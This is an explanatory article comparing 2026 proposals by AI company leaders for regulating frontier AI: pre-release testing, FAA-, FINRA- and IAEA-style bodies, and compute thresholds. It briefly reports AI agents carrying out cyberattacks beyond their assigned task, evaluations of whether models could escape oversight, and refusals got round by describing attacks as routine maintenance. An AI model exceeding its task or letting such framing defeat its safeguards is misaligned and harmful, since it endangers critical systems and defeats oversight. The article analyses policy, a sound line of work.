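# Proposals by AI company leaders for a regulator of frontier AI

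## Frontier AI and how its developers came to ask for a regulator

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A single general-purpose model can write software, summarise a contract and answer questions about chemistry. Few companies train frontier models, and the best-known families are Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google DeepMind's Gemini. In the summer of 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind each asked in writing for some form of outside oversight. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* described this as the first time the three rivals had gone on record with the same diagnosis and similar remedies. Altman had also asked for a regulator in 2023 but had since backed away from the idea.

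### How companies build and test frontier models

Older AI systems mostly learned one task each, such as translation, from many labelled examples. A frontier model learns from an enormous body of text and can then do many tasks it was not individually trained to do. Microsoft described the hardware this takes in its policy blueprint *Governing AI* of 25 May 2023. OpenAI developed GPT-4, then its leading model, on infrastructure that Microsoft had built for OpenAI's exclusive use near Des Moines, Iowa. The supercomputer there had more than 285,000 ordinary processor cores and more than 10,000 graphics processors, the chips that do most of the arithmetic.

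AI researchers call that arithmetic "compute", meaning the computing work that goes into training or running a model. They count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. More compute has tended to yield more capable models, consistently enough that researchers speak of "scaling laws". Altman has named algorithms and data as two other sources of capability, and better algorithms get more capability out of the same compute. For that reason Microsoft called compute a workable but imperfect stand-in for capability, and said it was unlikely to remain one.

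Running a finished model also requires large data centres, but not the highly specialised machinery needed for training. A regulator could therefore step in while a company is training a model or when it is about to release one. Most of the 2026 plans start with the second option, called pre-release review.

A regulator needs evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or how it behaves, because developers can't predict a model's abilities from its design. Microsoft acknowledged in 2023 that, even after rigorous testing, it had sometimes discovered the limits of a model's capabilities only through controlled releases to users. In an early outside evaluation that year, the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, tested whether GPT-4 and Claude could evade human oversight and become hard to shut down. It concluded that neither model was capable enough to do so.

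Most of the case for singling out a few companies is that only they can afford to train frontier models, and their newest models are the most likely to have abilities nobody has seen before. Thousands of other firms build products on those models, and a rule can target the developers without applying to these firms.

### The first request, and the retreat

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Altman testified before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness which rules they would impose if it were up to them. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Altman first proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke the licence. He also proposed safety tests that a model would have to pass before deployment, such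 as a test of whether it could copy itself and escape onto outside computers, and audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

Later in the session, Altman told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for when models approach artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, not for what models could do in 2023.

The other witnesses disagreed with each other. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration conducts for medicines. Christina Montgomery of IBM saw no need for a new agency and thought rules should apply to particular uses of AI, such as in elections, rather than to the technology itself. The idea of a federal AI agency was popular among the senators. The law firm Pillsbury counted Richard Durbin, two other Democrats and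 the Republican Lindsey Graham among the supporters.

Microsoft endorsed Altman's call nine days after the hearing and made a more detailed proposal. Its blueprint called for a new regulator that would license the training and deployment of the most capable models. Developers would give advance notice of large training runs. The data centres would need licences too, and their operators would in some cases have to check who their customers were, as banks do to prevent money laundering.

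Congress never created the agency. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 imposed testing and reporting requirements on developers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025, according to the law firm Linklaters.

By then the companies had changed their position too. On 8 May 2025 Altman testified again in the Senate, this time before the Commerce Committee. Its chairman, Ted Cruz, asked how much harm a "heavy-handed prior approval" process would do in the race with China. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered. Microsoft had offered two years earlier to help governments write the conditions for a licence, but its president, Brad Smith, agreed with Altman and warned that pre-approval requirements would slow innovation.

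Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, called Altman's reversal a notable shift in posture and summarised him as rejecting any requirement that developers vet their systems before release. The exchange was narrower than that, because Cruz had asked a loaded question about government approval on a European model. When Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough, Altman said no, "some policy is good", but admitted to a growing fear that it could go too far. His 2023 proposal was for future systems, but a test that a model must pass before deployment is still a form of prior approval, and in 2025 he did not suggest keeping it for later. On the more modest idea that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) should set AI standards, he said it might help but wasn't needed. Schatz, a Democrat, remarked that nobody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style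 pre-approval either, so the idea had lost its sponsors in both parties as well as in the industry.

### What changed in 2026

A jump in the ability of AI models to attack computer systems revived the idea of a regulator. Earlier models could help a skilled person look for flaws in software. The House Republican Policy Committee (2026) says the new ones can find previously unknown flaws on their own, write working code to exploit them and carry out complex operations with little human input. Mondaq, a legal news service, says Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber prompted the Trump administration's change of position.

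Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (10 June 2026) gives the fullest account of why this should change the law. It says that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already believed that AI might one day help someone build a biological weapon, or might itself act in dangerous ways, but nobody knew what form the risks would take, how to test for them or what would reduce them. A law written then would probably have aimed at the wrong things. Amodei cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that a technology's effects are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily, as well as Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary safety policy. Fixed lists of requirements in that policy tended to go wrong. Items that mattered very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort, while some of the biggest risks were missing. A company can rewrite its own policy when this happens,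 but legislation is much harder to change.

Anthropic backed transparency laws, which require developers to disclose their safety procedures and test results and to report serious incidents. California, New York and Illinois adopted versions of these laws. The idea was to collect evidence first and write precise rules once the risks were clearer.

Amodei now thinks that time has come. His main evidence is Claude Mythos Preview, which showed that frontier AI could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. Disclosure alone does not stop developers from releasing models that their own tests show to be dangerous, so Amodei wants binding rules, like those for aircraft, that would block the release of unsafe models. The rules would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

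The argument for binding rules is strong for cyberattacks. The evidence comes from Anthropic's own product, which invites suspicion, but an administration that disliked AI regulation looked at the same class of models and changed course. Amodei offers forecasts for the other three areas, saying that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious risks from autonomous AI "may not be far behind". Anthropic held off in 2023 because the risks had no clear shape, and by that standard the case is much better for cyberattacks than for the other areas.

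The case for regulating the other areas rests on speed. Congress can take several years to act, and Amodei writes that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. If legislators wait for a biological equivalent of Mythos, their evidence may come from a disaster, and attackers may have a much larger advantage over defenders in biology than in computing. This argument is reasonable, but it differs from "the risks are clearly here", and lawmakers who act on it would have to accept some of the guesswork that Amodei wanted to avoid three years earlier.

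The other two companies stress different things. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) gives most weight to recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build more capable successors, and says policymakers have no reliable way to measure it. Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, starts with cybersecurity, as Amodei does, but dwells on the commercial and geopolitical race, in which the technology is advancing faster than anyone's understanding of it. In September Amodei also discussed self-improvement and an incident in which AI agents carried out cyberattacks beyond their assigned task.

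### What Washington already had

The federal government was already testing advanced AI models when the proposals were made. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department's NIST, evaluates models under agreements with their developers, often before public release. OpenAI and Anthropic were the first to sign, CIO Dive reported, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI on 5 May 2026. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

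Developers often give CAISI a version of the model with its safeguards reduced or removed. If a model refuses to help with a cyberattack, testers learn little about whether it could. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. All of this depends on the developers' consent. OpenAI has asked Congress to make CAISI permanent, with clear legal powers and enough money, which suggests that it lacks these now.

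President Trump then signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The White House had planned a ceremony for 21 May but postponed it over worries about American competitiveness. In the meantime, the period for government review fell from 90 days to 30, according to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*.

Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), federal agencies first develop classified benchmarks of what AI models can do in cyberspace, and the director of the National Security Agency decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they plan to release it to "other trusted partners". That release can be earlier than the public release, which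 news summaries tend to give as the end of the 30 days. The government and the developer can also choose together which of those partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early so that they can repair their systems.

The scheme is voluntary, and the order explicitly does not authorise any mandatory licence or pre-clearance. The scheme covers models based only on their cyber capability, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would fall outside it. The order does not mention CAISI, the only federal body that has done dozens of these evaluations, though the Commerce Department takes part through NIST.

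Government review has been less voluntary in practice than in the text. Axios reported that fears about cyberattacks twice led officials to improvise regulation that summer, restricting or delaying access first to Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then to OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The next review went more smoothly, at least in public. In Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), Altman called the government's examination of OpenAI's forthcoming Astra model a "productive process". Still, if the government can delay a release without a written procedure, the developer has a commercial reason to want one, apart from any concern about safety.

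### The proposals of 2026

By July the industry had largely come to support outside testing. Fortune (2026) listed Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, among those who endorsed Hassabis's plan. Under that plan, a voluntary review could later become a condition of selling in the United States, which is close to the pre-approval that Smith had warned the Senate about fourteen months earlier. OpenAI has only partly returned to its earlier position. Its blueprint would make testing mandatory but leave the release decision to the developer, which is much less strict than the revocable licence Altman described in 2023.

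The blueprint's cover is dated 2 June, but OpenAI announced it on 3 June in a web post, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026). The day of Hassabis's essay comes from Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). The days of Amodei's two later essays come from The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* and Lifland's reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026).

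- **2 June:** OpenAI proposes mandatory testing by a stronger CAISI, with no power to block a release.
- **10 June:** Amodei proposes a regulator on the lines of the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block a release.
- **June or July:** Altman, in the *Financial Times*, proposes a US-led international forum modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.
- **14 July:** Hassabis proposes a standards body that industry would fund and the federal government oversee.
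- **12 September:** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower growth in AI capabilities.
- **30 November:** Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, sets out principles for legislation to that end.

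## Four designs for the regulator

Amodei, Hassabis, OpenAI and Altman would all have outsiders test frontier models, but they would give the job to very different bodies. The first three propose American bodies, while Altman proposes an international forum that could exist alongside any of them.

To compare the proposals, suppose an American company has trained a model called Heron and plans to release it in 30 days. Every proposal would cover a model this powerful. Heron can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations and write code to exploit them. The company has trained it to refuse such requests, but a user can get around the refusals by describing the work as routine maintenance.

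### A safety authority modelled on the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) is the US agency responsible for the safety of civil aircraft. Amodei picked it as a model because aeroplanes, like cars and medicines, are essential to the economy and can kill large numbers of people if someone designs or operates them badly. Congress created the agency in 1958, and federal law bars anyone from operating a civil aircraft without a certificate that it is fit to fly. For a new airliner, the process runs roughly as follows:

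1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which is the FAA's approval of a design.
2. The FAA and the manufacturer settle which safety rules the design has to meet. If the aircraft has a feature that the existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it.
3. They agree on how the manufacturer will prove that it meets each rule, for example by calculation, laboratory test or test flight.
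4. The manufacturer carries out the tests. FAA engineers review results and FAA pilots fly the aircraft, but the agency delegates much of the checking to authorised employees of the manufacturer.
5. The FAA issues the type certificate. It also has to approve the factory's production system, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate.
6. Once the aircraft is in service, the manufacturer and the airlines report defects. The FAA can order repairs to every aircraft of that type, or ground them all.

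An all-new airliner usually takes five years or more to get through this process. The burden of proof is on the manufacturer throughout, so if the FAA does nothing, the aircraft stays on the ground.

Anthropic (2026) worked out the details of the AI version in its *Advanced AI Framework*, which it released with Amodei's essay. Congress would put a government agency in charge, though Anthropic does not say which one. Each developer would test its own models for the four kinds of risk that Amodei listed and publish a risk report at least every six months. Each would also have to engage at least one independent evaluator, who would see the unredacted report, work with the company's most capable models, question the company and publish a review.

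After reading these documents, the agency could step in if any required ones were missing, if the evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest, or if the evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly. It could also step in if the developer or the evaluator found that the models, as deployed with their safeguards, still posed a significant risk of catastrophe. The agency could impose fines, ban the developer from releasing more models until it fixes the problem and, in extreme cases, limit the use of models already on the market.

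This is much looser than aircraft certification. The FAA must approve an aircraft before it can fly, whereas an AI model could go on sale unless the agency found grounds to block it. Anthropic ties the evaluator's review to the six-monthly risk report, not to each launch, so on that wording a model could reach customers before an outsider had published anything about it. Anthropic also offers legislators several optional limits on the agency. One would make it sue for a remedy instead of imposing one, with a fast track or a temporary order when a catastrophe is imminent. Another would forbid it to act on its own assessment of the risk. The FAA certifies aircraft under neither restriction, and an agency under both would look more like a prosecutor than a licensing office.

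Amodei takes a firmer position in his essay, writing that a model's release should be "blocked or reversed" if the model does not meet high safety standards. This is much closer to what the FAA does. The framework is probably less firm because there are so few standards to certify models against. The FAA's rules come from decades of accidents and investigations, and Anthropic admits that a mature set of independent evaluators does not exist yet. It suggests that policymakers could start with a lighter version and tighten it as the evaluators improve.

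Government staff could do the testing, or the government could authorise and inspect private organisations that do it, an arrangement Amodei calls "regulatory markets". A developer that chooses and pays its own private evaluator will be tempted to look for a lenient one. To counter this, Anthropic proposes paying evaluators from public money or a common industry fund, having government agencies rate them, and randomly assigning highly rated evaluators in high-stakes cases.

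Under this design, what happens to Heron depends heavily on the evaluator's review. If the evaluator concludes that the maintenance trick leaves a significant risk of catastrophe, the agency can ask a court to restrict Heron. But if the evaluator judges the safeguards good enough and the agency's own experts disagree, the strictest version of Anthropic's limits would prevent those experts from acting on their disagreement.

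### A private body modelled on FINRA

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers, is a private, not-for-profit organisation funded by its members' fees, according to its *2025 Industry Snapshot*. Its *Financial Reports and Policies* projects operating revenue of about $1.6 billion for 2026.

FINRA's power comes from Congress by way of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates the stock market. The law requires brokers to join a registered association, and FINRA is the only one, as the Heritage Foundation's *Reforming FINRA* explains. FINRA writes rules for its members, but the SEC has to approve them, generally after public comment. According to FINRA's *Serving Investors and Members* (2024), the SEC also examines FINRA regularly, and every three years the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal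 agencies for Congress, reviews how well the SEC does this.

Within those bounds FINRA can enforce its own rules and federal securities law, and its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies* lists disciplining firms and their staff as part of its statutory mission. A broker can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. FINRA's power over firms depends on compulsory membership, because a firm it expels has nowhere else to register and can't go on selling securities to the public.

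Hassabis wants something similar for frontier AI, which he calls a Standards Body. The United States would set it up, though he leaves open whether Congress or the White House would do so. Industry would provide most of the money, and the body would need a lot of it to hire first-rate technical staff and get enough compute to test models at scale. He told Axios that independent members would hold a majority on the board. He has in mind winners of the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and other experts of that standing. Industry, government and the open-source community would also have seats. On FINRA's board, too, public governors outnumber the industry's representatives, and they cannot have a material business relationship with a broker (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*).

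At first, developers would voluntarily give the Standards Body their models up to 30 days before release. The body would test them, with help from federal agencies and the national laboratories where national security is involved. Once the tests had proved "effective and robust", a model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the US market. Hassabis thinks this requirement could follow quickly, and he told Axios that he wanted the body running before the end of 2026.

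Hassabis does not say who decides that the tests are good enough, or which law would make passing them compulsory. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, a deep-learning pioneer and scientific director of the AI safety non-profit LawZero, understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted "a clear and precise roadmap" to a mandatory system. He also asked for independent audits of whether companies meet the standards.

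Kahn cites a Bloomberg report that Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, helped develop a proposal for an AI standards body under the SEC, and that the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing it in July. The SEC would be an odd supervisor for tests of biological and cyber risk, but it is the only federal agency with explicit statutory authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations and oversee them. That authority was written for securities markets, however, and AI companies would not have to join a body like FINRA unless a law required them to.

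The later stage would also be stricter than the comparison with FINRA suggests. FINRA mostly supervises firms and the people who work for them, and it does not test each share before a broker may sell it. Hassabis's body would test the product and could keep it off the market, as the FAA does with aircraft. Axios contrasted Amodei's plan, which includes the power to block releases from the first day, with Hassabis's, which starts voluntarily and "could harden". That contrast is accurate for the start, but in the later stage the Standards Body would require every frontier model to pass its tests before release in the United States, which is more than Anthropic's framework demands.

 

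Nguyen and colleagues would have separate institutions write the standards, build the test equipment and run the tests. AI companies would not fund the standards. Industry would pay for shared testing tools, and public-interest organisations, such as the research institute RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology, would run the evaluations. Companies would commit funding and model access together, for several years at a time, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This addresses the objection to Hassabis's plan that the companies would be paying their own evaluators. But it loses that plan's main political attraction, because someone other than the industry would have to pay for the standards.

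Leaders of rival companies welcomed Hassabis's essay. Nadella called it "an important piece" and said the aim was to promote innovation while avoiding "any one model drop that breaks the world", TechCentral reported. Musk called it a thoughtful framework and "a good starting point for discussions". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "excellent" and said, in a remark quoted by Axios, that everyone at the frontier now agrees on third-party testing as a basis for standards and policy.

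Musk and Clark endorsed only the general direction of Hassabis's plan. Musk committed himself to very little, and Clark praised the part that Anthropic already supported. Anthropic still wants the government to have legal power to block or deter a dangerous release, while Hassabis would postpone granting that power.

During the voluntary stage, Heron's developer could decline to submit it. If the company did submit it, the testers would probably find the maintenance trick and ask for a repair, but the company could release Heron anyway. In the mandatory stage, Heron would fail and stay out of the US market until it passed. The company could still offer it abroad, unless other countries adopted the same test. The rule would cover foreign models too, but TechCentral notes that Hassabis does not explain how an American body would get Chinese developers to submit their models. A developer that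 wants American customers has much more reason to cooperate than one that publishes an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run.

### A testing centre without a veto

OpenAI would build on CAISI, which already tests models by agreement with their developers. In OpenAI's plan, Congress would make CAISI permanent, and its director would report to the commerce secretary or another senior member of the Cabinet. CAISI would also get freer hiring rules, like those Congress gave the federal semiconductor subsidy programme, and access to classified computers powerful enough to test frontier models.

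Testing would become compulsory only after CAISI had built up its staff and equipment. The most capable models would then need a CAISI evaluation of their capabilities and safeguards before public release. CAISI would recommend fixes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model. The developer would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded.

CAISI would also face a legal deadline. If it missed the deadline because it lacked people or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, who went through OpenAI's blueprint provision by provision, argues that the requirement therefore binds only to the extent that CAISI can keep up with every frontier release. A deadline would prevent an underfunded agency from holding up a harmless model indefinitely, but it would also mean that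 Congress could make the whole requirement ineffective by cutting the agency's budget. This is a practical worry because CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months in the job, and Kahn wrote that the centre was believed to have lost influence in power struggles within the administration.

OpenAI's proposal would add some indirect pressure by barring federal agencies from using frontier systems that had skipped a recognised safety evaluation, and by not giving developers blanket protection from liability for severe harm. CAISI would also certify private assessors, who would periodically examine what a test at release can miss, such as powerful models that a company uses only internally and progress towards recursive self-improvement. Khan doubts that creating this new profession is the best place to start. She suggests that a government team might be faster and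 more independent, given that there are roughly five frontier developers to cover.

In Heron's case, CAISI would report that the model's refusals are easy to get round and recommend a fix. The company could release Heron on schedule, but it would have to tell the public what CAISI had found and how the company had responded. Few companies would want to disclose that they had left such a flaw unfixed, so the design relies on the fear of embarrassment and lawsuits instead of a veto. It would work best on a company with a reputation and a lot of money to lose.

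### An international forum modelled on the IAEA

Altman set out his international proposal in the *Financial Times* on 1 July. He wanted a US-led forum to set standards, impartially analyse AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). Government representatives, independent technical experts and others would take part. Altman also thought the forum could act as a check on the AI companies themselves and on the commercial pressure to race.

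In February, Altman said at a summit in India that the world might need "something like an IAEA" for AI, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). In June, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that an international organisation should make it possible to slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

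The forum would get its authority by giving countries stable access to the most advanced models in return for adopting its standards, according to ECO's *O plano de Sam Altman para “tornar a IA segura para todos”* (2026), a Portuguese account of the article. The Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος adds, in *Σαμ Άλτμαν* (2026), that companies in those countries would have to renew their certification regularly to keep their access.

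The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, rests on a similar exchange. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and the treaty supports their access to peaceful nuclear technology. A government declares its nuclear material and the plants that hold it. Inspectors visit the plants, count and weigh the material, take samples and compare the results with the plant's records. They use cameras and tamper-evident seals to monitor the material between visits. If a country has accepted an additional protocol, inspectors can also visit other sites and look for traces of undeclared work. If they find a violation, the agency's board can report the country to the UN Security Council. The IAEA itself can punish a country only by curtailing the agency's assistance and suspending the country's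 membership rights.

The system works as well as it does because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are scarce and measurable. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough to make a nuclear explosive, so its inspectors know how large a discrepancy matters.

A frontier model has no equivalent of those kilograms. SiliconANGLE points out that inspectors can physically examine an aircraft or an enrichment plant, while companies train models inside data centres that outsiders can barely see into. An inspector could count a data centre's chips and measure its electricity use, but the same chips can train a new model or run an existing one for customers. The finished model is a set of files that someone can copy without removing the original. Its dangerous abilities show up only in testing, and further training can change them. An AI inspectorate would therefore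 need the developer's cooperation or trustworthy records of how the chips had been used.

The IAEA is also a better political precedent for two powers agreeing to restrain other countries than for two powers restraining each other. Altman argues, in SiliconANGLE's summary, that rival powers have found ways to govern dangerous technologies together. The IAEA did start work while the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their arsenals, but it did not inspect those arsenals. Its full inspections apply to countries without nuclear weapons, and the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises choose which civilian sites to open. In AI, the countries that most need inspecting are the United States and China, whose companies build the leading models.

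Altman's bargain has the same weakness with Heron. The promise of access to frontier models might persuade a government or a bank to follow the forum's rules, but it offers little to a company that builds such models itself. Losing foreign customers would hurt the company more, and Axios lists market access as part of Altman's leverage. Even then, the forum could only refuse to certify Heron's developer. National governments would have to use their own laws to keep Heron out of their markets.

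A group of political leaders has asked for an institution with a wider base. On 21 September, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, backed by 22 leaders, the Hindustan Times (2026) reported. The signatories include the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa and the president of the European Commission. They want developers to accept mandatory testing before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They also ask UN members to consider a new UN-linked institution that would write standards, make it possible to check compliance and convene governments once AI models pass certain capability thresholds.

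The call binds nobody and leaves the thresholds to later negotiation. The United States, China, Britain and France did not sign it. Altman's forum would have American models to offer but would ask other countries to accept American leadership. The UN institution could claim to represent far more of the world, but its sponsors don't control the companies it would need to inspect. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published on the same day as the leaders' call, repeats the company's argument that the United States should lead and asks for common measurements and shared rules for reporting incidents.

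Other forums are competing for the same role. The UN held the first meeting of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July, and China wants to build an alternative set of institutions, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the Federal Communications Commission, gave a warning about all such bodies in remarks reported by TechCentral. He said that international standards for banks and against money laundering worked because breaking them carried real penalties, and that with voluntary compliance the result is "only a suggestion, not a standard".

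### What would happen to Heron

The table covers the case where the testers find the hole in Heron's safeguards and the company wants to release Heron anyway. Hassabis's plan has two rows because its voluntary and mandatory stages lead to opposite results.

| Body | Who creates it and who pays | Source of authority | Outcome for Heron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's safety authority | Congress creates it; public money or a pooled industry fund could pay evaluators | A new federal law, possibly enforced only through the courts | The agency can seek restrictions if the developer's or evaluator's assessment finds a significant risk of catastrophe |
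| Hassabis's Standards Body, voluntary stage | The United States sets it up; industry pays most of the cost | The developers' consent | The company can release it |
| Hassabis's Standards Body, mandatory stage | As above | A legal requirement that does not exist yet | It stays out of the US market until it passes |
| OpenAI's stronger CAISI | Congress creates and funds it | A federal law that requires evaluation but not approval | The company can release it, but must publish the findings and its response |
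| Altman's international forum | Governments, led by the United States; no reported funding plan | An agreement among its members | The forum can refuse certification, and governments decide whether to act on that |

A case similar to Heron's occurred in June 2026, when none of these bodies existed. Amazon researchers got round a safeguard in Anthropic's Fable 5, by Anthropic's account simply by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. TechCentral reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, then placed Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 under export controls, days after their launch. Anthropic disputed how serious the problem was but had to disable both models worldwide overnight. It spent about two and a half weeks negotiating with officials, with no set procedure to follow. Under Hassabis's plan, testers would have applied a published protocol before the launch, and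 the company would have worked with them on flaws found later. But the government would still have its export-control powers, so it could force a model off the market in the same way even if the model had passed every test.

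## Which models and developers would be covered

Heron was an easy case, because nobody proposes to exempt a model that can help someone break into power stations. Most models are harder to classify. A law could cover a model based on the compute used to train it, the size of the company that trained it, or what it can do in tests. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) paper comparing American state bills with foreign rules, warns that disagreements over scope have often been serious obstacles to legislation.

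### Training compute and company size

Anthropic's June framework would cover a developer only if it trains models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and also passes one of two financial thresholds: annual AI revenue above $500 million, or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. Amodei uses the same figures. A bank that spends billions on AI but trains only small models would be exempt, as would a university that trained a very large model on a modest budget.

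A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, with a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and a token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of six. The formula uses "active" parameters because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token.

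For a model with 200 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens, the calculation gives 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹³) = 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than twice Anthropic's threshold.

Two other American proposals set the threshold ten times higher, and this model would fall outside both. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a US House bill that Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), uses the same threshold and also requires the developer to have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. According to ARI, only the largest training runs reach that threshold.

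David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser and now co-chair of his science and technology council, thinks Anthropic's proposed threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP is much too low. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he said on 30 November that leading models take roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, about 100 times more. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces an October post in which he wrote that a draft bill by Anthropic would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley".

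He would be right about a rule based on compute alone. If a chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training and rents for $2 an hour, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. Many start-ups can raise that much, and more will cross the threshold as chips get cheaper. At the same rates, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs about $140 million, which is much closer to what people would expect a frontier developer to spend.

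But the June framework's money thresholds also exclude most start-ups, whatever they train. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*, the rules would capture only a small number of companies. Cesar Fernandez, who handles state and local government relations for Anthropic, told WIRED that it was hard to imagine a start-up with $500 million in annual revenue. WIRED wrote that a handful could reach that level, given the billions of dollars it now takes to compete at the frontier. But such a start-up would be small only compared with Google, and it's hard to see why it should be exempt.

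The FRONTIER Act uses money differently. Any developer of a frontier model, however small, would have to publish a report on the model's capabilities and risks when it released one. Heavier duties would depend on the company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists two higher tiers:

- **Large developers** have revenue above $50 million and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development. They would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year.
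- **Very large developers** have revenue above $5 billion and have spent at least $10 billion on AI development. They would also need a licensed outside organisation to assess them continuously.

The bill adds up the figures for affiliated companies, so a developer couldn't get into a lower tier by splitting itself up. But each tier requires both the revenue and the spending. A laboratory that raised $15 billion from investors, spent it all on training and sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier. Anthropic's version, in which either revenue or spending is enough, would cover it. The difference matters because a developer with a very capable model might use it for its own research before selling anything.

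### What a compute threshold misses

The formula above covers the stage in which a model learns from a fixed body of text. Developers usually follow this with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and is trained to repeat what led to good answers. Training a model with 100 billion active parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text, for example, takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under Anthropic's threshold. If the model then generates 2 trillion tokens of attempted answers and learns from them, it uses about two operations per parameter to generate each token and another six to learn from it. This adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

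Whether the law covers this model depends on whether reinforcement learning counts toward training compute. The FRONTIER Act counts both reinforcement learning and fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a finished model. Anthropic's framework refers only to "training FLOP", so it would need the same clarification.

A threshold based on training compute, however well drafted, would not count the compute that a model uses when it answers. A model with 200 billion active parameters needs about 4 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. If a user lets it write 10 million tokens of reasoning about a problem instead of 1,000, it uses 10,000 times as much compute and may solve a problem it would otherwise have failed, but its training total stays the same.

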